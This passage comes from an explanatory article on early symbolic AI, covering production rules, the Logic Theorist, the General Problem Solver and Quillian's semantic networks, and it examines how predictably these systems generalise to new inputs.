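# Early symbolic AI systems: what they achieved and how predictably they generalised

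## What a symbolic system is and what predictable generalisation means

In symbolic artificial intelligence, people write knowledge and methods of reasoning into a program explicitly, as symbols, rules and search procedures. This was the dominant approach to AI from the mid-1950s to the 1980s. Its programs, called symbolic systems, proved theorems in logic, worked out the structure of molecules, advised physicians on antibiotics and configured computers for customers. The behaviour of a learned system, such as the neural networks behind present-day chatbots, comes mainly instead from parameters (adjustable numbers) that a training procedure has fitted to data.

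Researchers worked on both symbolic programs and learning machines from the start. *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (Newell, 1983) describes how they split into two communities between 1955 and 1965. One worked with continuous quantities, looked to the nervous system for ideas and built machines that learned to recognise patterns. The other wrote programs that solved problems and played games, and it kept the name "artificial intelligence". By 1971 the international AI conference had stopped accepting papers purely about pattern recognition. Newell had co-written some of the first symbolic programs and admitted to being a partisan in this history.

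Whether a person can predict what a symbolic system will do with a new input depends on the system and on which part of its behaviour they want to predict. Symbolic systems have a reputation for predictability because their rules can be read, which seems to make it possible to work out their behaviour in advance.

### Symbols, rules and the engine that applies them

A symbol is a pattern in a machine's memory that stands for something else. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1976) say that an expression designates an object if the machine, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The choice of symbol is arbitrary. A program that stores facts about a woman called Ada could represent her as "Ada", "P17" or any other string, because it works only with the links between that string and others.

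On this basis Newell and Simon proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis: a machine that stores symbol structures, and has processes to create, change and destroy them, "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that any generally intelligent system will turn out on analysis to be such a machine, and "sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough machine of this type to show general intelligence. They offered this as an empirical claim, which evidence could overturn. The hypothesis concerns what symbol systems can do, so a system could support it and still behave in ways its builders did not expect.

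Many symbolic systems hold their knowledge as production rules, which have the form "if these conditions hold, do or conclude this". A rule may contain variables, such as X and Y, which can stand for any item as long as each letter stands for the same item throughout the rule. The stored facts and rules make up the knowledge base, and a separate general program, the inference engine, applies them to a particular problem. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a book on the medical program MYCIN, presents this division as the basic design of an expert system, a program that solves specialist problems with knowledge taken from human experts. The division lets builders add or correct a rule without rewriting the engine.

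### A small example

Consider a knowledge base with one rule: if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z. It also holds three facts:

- Ada is a parent of Ben.
- Ben is a parent of Cleo.
- Cleo is a parent of Dan.

An engine that uses forward chaining starts from known facts and applies rules to reach new ones. This rule needs two parent facts in which the child in one is the parent in the other. The three facts give nine ordered pairs, counting each fact paired with itself, and only two fit. With X = Ada, Y = Ben and Z = Cleo, the engine concludes that Ada is a grandparent of Cleo. With X = Ben, Y = Cleo and Z = Dan, it concludes that Ben is a grandparent of Dan. It adds both conclusions to the knowledge base and applies the rule again. The rule's conditions mention only parents, so the new grandparent facts lead to no further conclusions and the engine stops.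 Ada is also Dan's great-grandparent, but the engine can't derive this because the knowledge base has no rule about great-grandparents.

Suppose we add two facts about people the rule's author had never heard of, that Noor is a parent of Omar and that Omar is a parent of Petra. The same rule yields the conclusion that Noor is a grandparent of Petra. Nobody has to edit the rule or supply examples of grandparents, and the conclusions about Ada's family don't change. A person with pencil and paper could have worked all this out in advance. If someone replaces "Ada" with "Zelda" throughout, the results change only in that name. This property is called renaming invariance.

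Backward chaining starts from a question and looks for rules and facts that would answer it. Suppose a user asks who Dan's grandparents are. The engine finds a rule whose conclusion has the right form, sets Z to Dan, and looks for some Y who is a parent of Dan. It finds Cleo in the facts, then looks for a parent of Cleo and finds Ben. Forward chaining gave the same answer, but backward chaining derives nothing about Noor's family along the way, and it can ask the user for missing facts. MYCIN worked mainly this way.

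### Search through states

Other problems require a sequence of actions. A program can represent such a problem as a set of states, with operators that turn one state into another and conditions on when each operator applies. Newell and Simon used elementary algebra as an illustration. With numbers filled in, the starting state might be the equation 5X + 4 = 2X + 10, and the goal any equation of the form "X = a number". Subtracting 2X from both sides gives 3X + 4 = 10, subtracting 4 gives 3X = 6, and dividing by 3 gives X = 2. The division operator applies only if the number in front of X is not zero, so it would never apply to 5X + 4 = 5X + 10, which has no solution.

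In that example each step removes a visible difference from the goal, and the program never has to try alternatives. Most problems do require trying alternatives. If every state leads to B further states, there are B^D possibilities in a search D steps deep, so ten choices at each of six steps make a million. Chess programs of the 1970s sometimes examined a million branches for a move, while Newell and Simon pointed out that grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred.

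The usual remedy is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that guides search but does not guarantee success. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* gives the example of a safe with three dials. Trying every combination will eventually open it. Listening for the tumblers to drop into place is a heuristic that is often much faster but sometimes fails.

### Four questions about predictability

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate indicators such as a system's performance or safety, and distinguishes it from average performance. It gives the example of six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an average score of 62.5%. One system's performance depends on how winding the road is, another's depends on how foggy it is, and two may follow no simple pattern. Knowing that a system does badly on winding roads or in fog would help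 a passenger plan a trip much more than knowing its average score.

In that paper, any method of forecasting counts, including a statistical model of the system's past results. The reputation of symbolic systems rests on a narrower property, predictable generalisation, which means that a person can work out in advance, from the rules and the procedure, how the system will behave on untried inputs. This narrower property still combines four questions, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

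- Are the system's conclusions valid, given its facts and rules?
- Which inputs do the rules cover?
- Will the system find an answer, and at what cost?
- What happens when an input falls outside the covered area?

It makes sense to put all four separately to each of the historical systems, from the General Problem Solver to Cyc.

The firmest guarantees concern validity. A procedure is sound if every conclusion it reaches follows from its premises, and the grandparent engine is sound for any family it is given. But soundness guarantees true conclusions only when the premises are true. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* reports that Babylonian scribes had catalogued large collections of if–then rules by about 650 BC. One rule was that if a horse enters a house and bites a man or an ass, the householder will die. An engine could apply that rule correctly and still reach a false conclusion.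 A further difficulty with expert systems is that many of their rules record only that one thing is evidence for another, so an engine can weigh the evidence exactly as the rules prescribe and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

A rule's conditions determine which cases it covers. The grandparent rule applies whenever the facts list one person as the parent of a second, and the second as the parent of a third. If someone records Ada as Ben's *mother* instead, the rule does not apply, because "mother" and "parent" are different symbols. The system cannot use that fact to infer that Ada is a grandparent until somebody adds a rule that mothers are parents. A careful reader can find such gaps by comparing the rules with the likely inputs, if there are few enough kinds of input to list. Newell and Simon noted that people can foresee the full range of variation when a task is limited in scope, and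 contrasted such tasks with broader ones that demand more knowledge.

A procedure is complete if it finds every conclusion or solution there is, which is separate from whether the answers it finds are valid. Forward chaining is complete and takes little computation on the family facts, but an engine that naively tests every pair of facts will examine a million pairs when there are a thousand facts. With some reasonable rules, forward chaining never finishes. Given the rule "if X is a person, then the father of X is a person" and the fact that Ada is a person, the engine will infer that Ada's father is a person, then that his father is, and so on without end.

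The order of the rules can matter too, once rules can overwrite memory. Davis and King's *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI* describes the basic cycle of a production system: the engine finds a rule that fits the current contents of memory, carries it out, and starts again with the changed contents. Rules influence one another only through this memory, so adding a rule is easy because no other rule has to call it. For the same reason, the overall behaviour may not be evident from reading the rules, even for very simple tasks. One example in the paper is a program by Don Waterman that adds two single-digit numbers and begins with five rules. If the fifth rule came before the first, the program would not add the numbers.

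Builders disagreed about which inference procedure is easiest to predict. In *Research on Expert Systems*, Buchanan (1981) argued that an engine must be simple enough for the expert who supplies the knowledge to predict the effect of adding to it, so he preferred the forward chaining of the chemistry program DENDRAL to MYCIN's backward chaining. Davis and King thought backward chaining was the easiest to follow because it mimics part of human reasoning. But the forward-chaining systems they found hard to follow had complex schemes for choosing among competing rules, so the simplicity of that choice may matter more than the direction of the chaining.

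On inputs outside the area they cover, symbolic systems are typically brittle, meaning that they fail sharply and often without warning. Suppose somebody loads the family program with company records that list Northco as the "parent" of Midco and Midco as the "parent" of Southco. The rule fits, so the engine reports that Northco is a grandparent of Southco. With the "mother" fact, the program only failed to draw a conclusion, but here it draws a nonsensical one that looks exactly like its correct ones. Anyone who knew that company records were coming could have predicted this result exactly, but nobody can tell from the rules which inputs will arrive. Buchanan listed this among the limits of the expert systems of the time, which contained little knowledge of their own assumptions and gave little guidance on whether a new problem suited them.

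### Generalising by rule and by statistics

"Generalisation" also has several senses. *Aligning generalization between humans and machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes generalisation as a process, as a product and as an operator. The process forms a general concept or rule from examples, or extends or adapts an existing one. The product is the resulting concept, rule or model. Generalisation as an operator means applying that product to new data.

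In the family example, a person carried out the process before the program existed. The product is the grandparent rule, and when the engine applies it to Noor, Omar and Petra, that is generalisation as an operator. In a learned system, the training procedure carries out the process, and the product is a model with fitted parameters. However, a person doesn't have to write the rules. For example, Ilievski and colleagues describe a method that learns the "grandparent" rule from background knowledge about parents.

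Their account of methods turns on how observations relate to models. Statistical methods infer a model of a whole population from a sample of observations. They handle large and complex data well, but one can expect them to generalise only within the areas that the observations cover, and the resulting model is typically a black box. Rule-based systems belong with what Ilievski and colleagues call knowledge-informed methods, which work from an explicit theory. People can inspect the theory to see how it will treat new cases, and it supports systematicity, the capacity to handle related combinations of the same parts. In exchange, such methods work only where people can formalise a theory with reasonable effort, and they have not matched the abilities of large language models. (Instance-based methods, a further group, compare each new case with stored ones.)

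Ilievski and colleagues write that knowledge-informed models "often" generalise in line with human expectations. The qualification is needed because an explicit theory helps most with predicting validity and coverage, and much less with predicting how long a search will take or what inputs users will eventually supply.

### Timeline, 1956 to the late 1980s

Over these three decades the emphasis moved from search towards knowledge. Newell recalled that by 1965 it had become clear that the main AI programs all relied on heuristic search. Some researchers then came to believe that the essence of intelligence was large amounts of specific knowledge, and partly because of this belief, expert systems emerged in the mid-1970s.

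| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1956 | The Dartmouth conference brings researchers in the new field together. List processing gives programs a way to build and link symbol structures. |
| About 1957 | The General Problem Solver appears. |
| 1959–60 | John McCarthy creates LISP, which becomes the usual programming language of symbolic AI. |
| Mid-1960s | Edward Feigenbaum and Joshua Lederberg start DENDRAL at Stanford. |
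| Late 1960s | Ross Quillian develops semantic networks, graphs of concepts with labelled links between them. |
| About 1972 | Work on MYCIN begins at Stanford. |
| 1976 | Newell and Simon publish the physical symbol system hypothesis. |
| About 1980 | R1 begins configuring computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. |
| Early 1980s | Douglas Lenat develops Eurisko, a program that rewrites its own rules. |
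| 1984 | Lenat starts Cyc, an attempt to encode common sense. |
| Late 1980s | Commercial interest in expert systems falls, and research on neural networks revives. |

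## The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

The Logic Theorist (LT) searched for proofs of theorems in elementary symbolic logic. Newell and Simon built it with Cliff Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation, and first described it in *The Logic Theory Machine* (Newell and Simon, 1956). The theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) records that Simon worked through the program by hand on 15 December 1955, and that a computer running it produced its first proof on 9 August 1956. In 1957 the three began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they hoped would handle many subjects with one set of methods.

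Both programs took only steps that their rules allowed, so any solution they found was valid, provided the rules were right. It was much harder to know in advance whether they would find a solution and how long it would take.

### How the Logic Theorist looked for a proof

A proof in this system is a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom, an earlier theorem, or a consequence of previous statements under the rules of logic. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) point out in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* that these rules, like those of a game, determine which steps are legal but not which ones help to reach a proof. The main procedure they had devised for generating every legal sequence in turn would have needed hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes.

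LT worked backward from the theorem it was trying to prove, using four methods:

- Substitution looks for a known theorem that turns into the desired one when the program replaces its variables, or swaps a connective such as "implies" for its definition.
- Detachment applies when the program wants to prove B and already has a theorem of the form "A implies B". It then tries to prove A.
- Two chaining methods apply when the program wants to prove "a implies c". If it has "a implies b", it tries to prove "b implies c". If it has "b implies c", it tries to prove "a implies b".

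(Newell and his co-authors called the last two forward and backward chaining. Both start from the desired conclusion, so the names don't have the meaning they later acquired in expert systems.)

Detachment and chaining replace one statement to be proved with another, and LT could apply all four methods again to the new statement. To limit the work, it first counted the levels, distinct variables and places for variables in each expression. It then tried substitution only in theorems whose counts were similar to those of the statement to be proved, about one theorem in ten.

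Newell and colleagues illustrate this with the theorem "p implies p". Substitution fails because LT finds no similar theorem to start from. Using detachment, LT finds that "p implies (p implies p)" is available, so it then has to prove p. It can't, because p stands for any statement, true or false. Later in the search, LT uses chaining and finds the theorem "p implies (p or p)". It then needs to prove "(p or p) implies p", which is an axiom, so the proof is complete.

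### Thirty-eight theorems out of fifty-two

In the main experiment, the researchers gave LT the axioms of *Principia* and then the first 52 theorems of its second chapter, in the book's order. LT stored each theorem it proved for use in later proofs. It proved 38 of the 52, or 73%. About half of these proofs took less than a minute, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took between 15 and 45 minutes.

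LT failed to prove the other fourteen, though all are genuine theorems, because its search ended before it reached a proof. The time it needed rose sharply, perhaps exponentially, with each additional step in a proof, and the program stopped searching after a while. More time might not always have helped, because a filter that discards nine theorems in ten can discard one that the proof needs. LT was sound, but its builders did not guarantee that it was complete.

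Two follow-up experiments show how much LT depended on the theorems it had stored. With all the earlier theorems in memory, LT had proved theorem 2.12 in one step, taking about ten seconds. The researchers then erased everything except the axioms, and LT could not prove it. When they restored just one earlier theorem, 2.03, LT found a three-step proof in fifteen minutes.

Storing more theorems could slow the Logic Theorist down. Theorem 2.48 took it about 45 minutes when it had all the earlier theorems, because it explored so many dead ends, but only about 15 minutes when it had just the axioms and theorem 2.16. Someone who could read every rule in the program and knew every theorem in its memory might easily have predicted the opposite.

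The program and the task together determine LT's behaviour completely, so it can be predicted in principle. In practice, Newell and colleagues wrote, the program was so complex that the only way to predict its behaviour in detail was to have a person simulate it by hand. That is a weak form of foresight, since the person does the same work as the machine, more slowly. Newell had expected this difficulty. In a 1955 design for a chess program, which Laird and Rosenbloom quote, he wrote of his mechanisms that "it is impossible to predict whether they will work".

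History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* reports that LT exceeded its inventors' expectations on theorem 2.85, which comes later in the same chapter, by finding a new and better proof. The rules of logic guaranteed that any proof LT printed would be valid, but nobody had worked out beforehand which proof it would find.

### Separating problem solving from the subject

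LT's heuristics were closely tied to symbolic logic. For GPS, Newell, Shaw and Simon planned to put the general methods in one part of the program and everything about a particular subject in another. They described this design in the conference paper *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer* (*Computers and Automation*, 1959). They also wanted a theory of human thinking, so they asked college students to solve logic problems while thinking aloud, and designed GPS to reproduce what the students did.

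GPS works with objects (its term for states) and operators. In logic, the objects are expressions and the operators are rules for rewriting them. For each subject, somebody also has to supply a list of possible differences between two objects, a ranking of those differences from hardest to easiest, and a table of connections that links each difference to the operators that can change it.

The general part of the program then uses means–ends analysis. It compares the present situation with the goal, picks an important difference, and looks for an action that reduces it. The paper's everyday example is a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can change. The car won't start, so it needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the people there don't know that the parent needs one, so the parent has to telephone them. Each obstacle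 to using a tool becomes a new problem of the same sort.

GPS does this with three types of goal, each with its own method.

| Goal | Method |
|---|---|
| Transform object *a* into object *b* | Compare the two and find the most important difference. Set up a goal to reduce it. If that succeeds, set up a goal to transform the resulting object into *b*. |
| Reduce a difference between *a* and *b* | Find an operator that the table of connections lists against this difference. Set up a goal to apply it to *a*. |
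| Apply an operator to *a* | Check whether *a* meets the operator's conditions. If so, produce the new object. If not, set up a goal to change *a* until it does. |

A transform goal leads to a reduce goal, which leads to an apply goal, which may lead back to another reduce goal. Rapaport (2001) shows in *G.P.S* that when an object does not meet an operator's conditions, the program reduces one difference between the two and then returns to the apply goal.

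GPS evaluates each goal before working on it and may reject it. In particular, it can reject a subgoal whose difference is no easier to remove than the one it was already working on. Without some such test, the program could keep generating subgoals indefinitely.

### A logic problem, step by step

In one of the paper's examples, GPS has to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The logic environment has twelve operators. Its ranking of differences puts missing or surplus variables first, followed by the number of times a variable occurs, the sign (whether there is a "not" in front), the connective, the grouping and, last, the order of the parts. Any difference in a whole expression outranks any difference inside one of its parts.

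| Current expression | Most important difference from the goal | Operator that GPS applies |
|---|---|---|
| R and (not-P implies Q) | Order of the two main parts | Swap the parts of an "and" |
| (not-P implies Q) and R | Connective in the left part | Replace "A implies B" with "not-A or B" |
| (P or Q) and R | Order within the left part | Swap the parts of an "or" |
| (Q or P) and R | None | |

In the second row, the replacement gives "not-not-P or Q", and the two negations cancel. Before choosing this operator, GPS considered another from the table of connections, one that converts between "or" and "and". Applying it required first changing "implies" to "or", which is another difference of connective and no easier to remove than the original. GPS therefore rejected that subgoal and moved on to the next operator in the table.

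These three steps took sixteen goals and subgoals. A reader with the table, the ranking and the rule for rejecting goals can reproduce all sixteen. Using the same general methods in an environment for trigonometry, GPS proved that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1 with 33 goals.

Means–ends analysis looks only one step ahead, so Newell, Shaw and Simon added a planning method. It removes some detail from a problem, solves the simpler version, and uses that solution as a plan for the original. In logic, the simpler version ignores connectives and the order of symbols. Planning can greatly reduce the search, because several short problems together are usually far easier than one long one. But a plan that works without the details may fail once they are restored. In their example, GPS could not carry out its first plan and succeeded with its second.

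### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. At the start all the disks are on one peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. (Researchers have since used the same puzzle to test language models.)

The pegs are labelled A, B and C, and the disks are numbered 1 to 3 from smallest to largest. All three disks start on A and must end on C. A suitable environment for GPS has one difference for each disk, which is that the disk is on the wrong peg, and ranks the largest disk's difference as the hardest. The table of connections links each disk's difference to the operator that moves that disk. The operator's only condition is that no smaller disk is on the peg the disk leaves or the peg it moves to.

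GPS starts with the hardest difference, which is that disk 3 is on A and should be on C. The relevant operator moves disk 3 from A to C, but disks 1 and 2 are in the way and must both go to B. The harder of these two differences concerns disk 2. Moving disk 2 from A to B requires disk 1 to be on C, and nothing prevents disk 1 from moving there. GPS can now act:

1. Move disk 1 from A to C.
2. Move disk 2 from A to B.
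3. Move disk 1 from C to B. Both smaller disks are now out of the way.
4. Move disk 3 from A to C. The hardest difference has gone.
5. Move disk 1 from B to A, because disk 2 has to go from B to C and disk 1 is on top of it.
6. Move disk 2 from B to C.
7. Move disk 1 from A to C.

With more disks, the method stays the same and only the length of the solution changes. Let T(n) be the number of moves for n disks. Before the largest disk can move, the other n − 1 must all be on the spare peg, which takes T(n − 1) moves. The largest disk then moves once, and the others need another T(n − 1) moves to get on top of it. So T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1, which gives

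T(n) = 2^n − 1.

Three disks take 7 moves, four take 15, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575. No solution can be shorter, because the largest disk has to move at least once and the smaller ones must be out of its way each time it moves.

In this case a person can predict nearly everything about GPS's behaviour, including that it will succeed, which moves it will make and how many. The same calculation shows that each extra disk roughly doubles the work, so a program that keeps a record of its goals will eventually run out of memory even if it never makes a wrong move.

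### When GPS is certain to succeed

Ernst (1969), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Success of GPS*, gave conditions under which GPS is certain to find a solution. They concern the relation between differences and operators, so a person can check whether a problem meets them before running GPS on it.

In outline, every difference needs an operator that can remove it. That operator may disturb easier differences but must leave harder ones alone, and preparing to apply it must also require work only on easier differences. Listing the differences in order of difficulty and the operators in the matching order then makes the table of connections triangular, with every entry on the diagonal or on one side of it.

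This is the table for the three-disk Tower of Hanoi. "Removes" means the operator can correct the difference, and "may block" means this disk could be in the operator's way.

| Difference | Move disk 3 | Move disk 2 | Move disk 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk 3 is on the wrong peg (hardest) | removes | | |
| Disk 2 is on the wrong peg | may block | removes | |
| Disk 1 is on the wrong peg (easiest) | may block | may block | removes |

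The upper right corner is empty because moving a small disk never shifts a larger one, and a larger disk never blocks a smaller one.

A table like this guarantees success for two reasons. First, once GPS has removed the hardest difference, it needs only operators for easier differences, and none of these can bring the hardest one back. The same argument applies to the next hardest difference, and so on until none are left. Second, every chain of subgoals must end. If an operator cannot yet be applied, the obstacles are all easier than the difference it is meant to remove, so each chain moves down the ranking. It stops at the latest when it reaches the easiest difference, whose operator can always be applied.

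The guarantee depends on the ranking as well as on the puzzle. GPS solves the puzzle perfectly when the largest disk is ranked as the hardest, but with the ranking reversed it would get stuck after one move. It would first move disk 1, the smallest, from A to C, where it belongs. It would next try to move disk 2 from A to C, but disk 1 would be in the way. Moving disk 1 again would mean working on a harder difference than the one GPS was trying to remove, so the test for subgoals would reject it.

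In many subjects, the differences cannot be ranked to give a triangular table. One logic operator rewrites "A or B" as "not (not-A and not-B)". When GPS uses it to correct a connective, it also changes the sign by putting a "not" in front of the whole expression, and differences of sign rank above differences of connective. Reversing the two ranks doesn't help, because GPS also uses this operator to correct signs, which would then disturb the higher-ranked connective. The 1959 logic environment therefore has no triangular table, and Ernst's result does not cover it.

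The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so GPS may still solve a problem that fails to meet them. They also don't limit how much computation a solution needs. A triangular table guarantees that GPS can solve the Tower of Hanoi with 64 disks, given enough time and memory, but the solution has about 18 billion billion moves.

### Eleven tasks

Until the mid-1960s, there was little evidence that GPS was general, because its versions had solved only three kinds of problem. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) documents a version with complete environments for only two, symbolic logic and the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a small boat.

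George Ernst and Newell therefore set out to extend the program's range. They reported the work in Ernst and Newell (1967), *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*, and in a book two years later. They tried GPS on eleven tasks, including well-known puzzles, symbolic integration, parsing sentences and continuing a series of letters. They had to find a way to express each problem so that the same general methods could work on it.

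GPS made no mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with four disks, as the analysis of the table predicts. This is the clearest case in which someone could have known the outcome beforehand.

GPS found the answer to the water-jug task by chance. In one version of the task, the aim is to get exactly two gallons into a five-gallon jug, using an eight-gallon jug, a tap and a sink. One solution is to fill the small jug, pour it into the large one, fill the small jug again, and top up the large jug from it. The large jug has room for only three more gallons, so two remain in the small one. After the second step, the small jug is empty, as it was at the start, so a program that compares the small jug with the goal would find no sign of progress even though it was halfway to the solution. Such differences provide little guidance for means–ends analysis, so success depends on the order in which the program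 happens to try things.

The Königsberg bridges task asks for a walk that crosses each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. Leonhard Euler showed in the eighteenth century that no such walk exists. Whenever a walker passes through an area, they use one bridge to enter and another to leave. Only the areas where the walk starts and ends can therefore have an odd number of bridges, and in Königsberg all four areas did. GPS could not determine that the task was impossible. Its operators crossed bridges, so it could try one route after another, but it could not reason about all routes at once. Running out of routes to try would not have shown that the task was impossible either, because a program that rejects goals by rules of thumb may reject one that would have worked.

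In gaining its wider range, the new version lost the ability to solve many of the logic problems that its predecessor had solved, and it ran out of memory on all but simple problems. Memory was already tight in the earlier GPS-2-2. According to Newell's guide, that version had about 16,000 words of working space on a computer with some 32,000 in total, and each goal took up 100 to 150 words. Even with nothing else to store, the space would have held only about 100 to 160 goals before the program had to use auxiliary storage. The short trigonometry proof used 33 goals.

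The eleven tasks are therefore good evidence that one set of methods can operate in many subjects, but much weaker evidence that the methods are effective in those subjects. Ernst and Newell also chose the tasks and prepared each one for the program, so the results don't show how GPS would have done on problems that other people had formulated.

### How general was it?

The *Computers and Automation* paper calls GPS "general" on the grounds that it keeps its problem-solving heuristics separate from the subject matter and can use the same heuristics on different subjects. The logic and trigonometry examples support this claim, as do the eleven tasks. The claim is about how the program is organised and doesn't cover how often it succeeds.

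The same paper was cautious on that question from the beginning. It said that heuristics often work, "but the results are variable and success is seldom guaranteed". It made a similar point about planning, and warned that its examples followed the correct path and so understated the amount of trial and error. It also expressed larger hopes, including that GPS might one day manage the common-sense thinking people use in daily life.

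A more serious objection is that people did much of the work before GPS started, by choosing the objects, operators and differences and ranking the differences. Newell's instructions for adding a subject to GPS-2-2 call for more than a dozen pieces, including an ordering of differences, a table of connections, and routines for comparing objects and testing whether they are similar. The river-crossing puzzle also needed a special routine for its moves, because they didn't fit the format that suited logic.

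These choices can decide whether GPS succeeds, as the reversed ranking of the disks shows. They can also contain most of the insight a problem requires. A person who has noticed that the largest disk should come first has already understood the Tower of Hanoi, and GPS then works out the consequences. This is a reason not to call GPS a general problem solver without qualification. It also helps to explain why GPS was so predictable on this puzzle, since a person had already found the structure that made the search easy.

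The researchers knew about this gap and tried to narrow it. The 1959 paper notes that a program could infer the table of connections by comparing each operator's input with its output. An operator that turns "A or B" into "B or A", for example, plainly affects order. The researchers also thought GPS should learn heuristics for particular subjects, such as reducing everything in trigonometry to sines and cosines. In 1982, Ernst and Michael Goldstein published a paper on discovering classes of problem-solving strategies mechanically.

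Laird and Rosenbloom likewise see it as a weakness of GPS that a programmer had to supply the initial formulation of each problem. They point out that a key part of solving any problem is knowing which operators and which aspects of the situation to include and which to ignore, and that GPS never addressed this directly. They also describe a weakness that Newell and Simon noticed themselves. Once a GPS subroutine had taken control, it could go deeper and deeper into an unpromising line of search because it had no access to the wider context. This observation helped lead Newell and Simon to production rules, which can respond to the current situation as a whole.

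Means–ends analysis became a staple of AI planning programs, with STRIPS as the classic example. Newell returned to the broader ambition in the 1980s with Soar, a problem-solving system he developed with Laird and Rosenbloom. Like GPS, Soar treats problem solving as a search through states using operators, but it stores its knowledge as production rules instead of relying on a single fixed method. When its rules don't settle what to do next, it automatically sets up a subgoal to resolve the impasse. It can then save the result as a new rule, a process called chunking, so it doesn't have to repeat the work. Soar's behaviour on a new problem therefore depends partly on which problems it has already solved, as LT's did on the theorems it had stored.

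## Semantic networks and inheritance

A semantic network stores knowledge as a graph, with concepts as nodes and the relations between them as labelled links. Sowa, in *Semantic Networks*, notes that philosophers, psychologists and linguists used such graphs long before anyone implemented them on computers, first for artificial intelligence and machine translation. Ross Quillian's doctoral thesis, supervised by Herbert Simon, did much to establish the idea in AI. GPS had been an attempt to find general methods of search, whereas Quillian asked how a program could store a large and varied body of knowledge, such as the meanings of English words, and use it to answer questions that nobody had in mind when entering the facts.

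Anyone can predict what a program with a simple network will conclude about a newly added concept. But two careful readers can reach different answers if the network's links have several possible meanings or its general facts have exceptions.

### Quillian's semantic memory

In *Semantic Memory*, Quillian (1966) took much of his material from an ordinary dictionary. He had spent two years trying to get a program to understand definitions written in English and had concluded that this was too difficult, so a person read each definition, decided what it meant and translated it into nodes and links.

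Each meaning of a word has exactly one "type" node, which heads its definition. Wherever that meaning appears in another definition, the network has a "token" node that points back to the type. For example, one definition of "plant" contains a token for "food", which points to the separate definition of food. Definitions use six kinds of link. The first leads from a class to one that contains it, and the second attaches a modifier, as "red" modifies "house". The third and fourth group alternatives and joint conditions, respectively. The last two work together and can relate any subject to any object through any third word.

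Quillian wanted the memory to store only facts that the program could not derive from others. What people know about typewriters is part of what they know about machines, but the memory needs only one copy because the definition of "machine" can point to "typewriter".

The program compared two words. It started from both type nodes and moved outward along the links, alternating between the two words. It marked each node it reached with the starting word and the node it had just left. When it reached a node already marked from the other word, it had found a connection, and it could use the marks to retrace the path in both directions. A separate program turned the path into rough English. This search method became known as spreading activation.

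The searches from "cry" and "comfort" met at "sad", because to cry is to make a sad sound and to comfort can be to make something less sad. For "plant" and "live", one result was that a plant is a structure that gets food from air, and that food is a thing a being has to take in to keep alive. The first half came from the definition of "plant" and the second from the definition of "food". Nobody had entered the connection between them, so Quillian considered it an inference rather than a retrieved fact.

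Quillian could look for the causes of the program's mistakes. When it compared "man" and "business", it produced a garbled statement, which he attributed to an error in coding a definition. On another occasion, he programmed it to insert "among other things" whenever it was about to state one fact out of several. It then produced a sentence that began "to cry, among other things, is, among other things, to make" and continued in the same way to the end. The program had followed the rule exactly, but Quillian had not foreseen how often the rule would apply.

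For lack of space, each memory he tested held the definitions of at most twenty words. Quillian calculated what would happen in a larger one. If every node leads to three others, the number of paths of up to ten steps from a single word is

3 + 3^2 + ... + 3^10 = 88,572.

Without the pointers from tokens to types, he expected only two branches at each node, which gives 2,046 paths. A memory of 850 words would contain about 360,000 pairs to compare. At ten connections per pair, it would produce more than 3.5 million short passages of text. A person could check any one of these link by link, but could hardly read them all beforehand.

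### The canary and the new bird

The best-known example of a semantic network is a tree of animals from Quillian's later work with the psychologist Allan Collins. According to *Capturing Concepts in a Semantic Net*, that work was based on versions of the memory model in Quillian's thesis. The tree is much tidier than anything in the thesis. Quillian had found earlier programs with a single fixed hierarchy too rigid for the variety of things people know, and in his own model any word could be the top of a hierarchy if a search began there.

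A small version of the tree might contain these facts:

| Concept | Is a kind of | Facts stored with it |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | | has skin, breathes, eats |
| Bird | animal | has wings, has feathers, can fly |
| Canary | bird | is yellow, can sing |

The network stores each property only once, with the most general concept it applies to, a principle that Collins and Quillian called cognitive economy. Canaries inherit the properties of birds and animals. To answer whether a canary can sing, the program finds the fact at the canary node. To answer whether a canary can fly, it goes up one link to "bird", and to answer whether a canary has skin, it goes up two links to "animal".

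If someone adds one link recording that a wren is a kind of bird, the network implies six facts about wrens: they have wings and feathers, can fly, have skin, breathe and eat. It does not imply that wrens are yellow or that they sing, because those facts are stored under canaries, although real wrens do sing. The program's author must decide separately whether it should answer "no" or "don't know" when it finds nothing.

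Inheritance saves more storage as the number of concepts grows. Storing the same six facts separately for a thousand kinds of bird would take 6,000 entries. With inheritance, it takes six facts, a thousand links to "bird" and one link from "bird" to "animal". If someone later adds "lays eggs" to the bird node, all thousand kinds inherit it. As long as the hierarchy is a tree and its general facts have no exceptions, a reader can predict both the answers and the number of steps needed to find them, which is at most one per level.

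### Do people climb the tree?

Collins and Quillian also proposed the tree as a theory of human memory. If people store each property once and move up the tree to find it, they should take longer to retrieve properties stored higher up.

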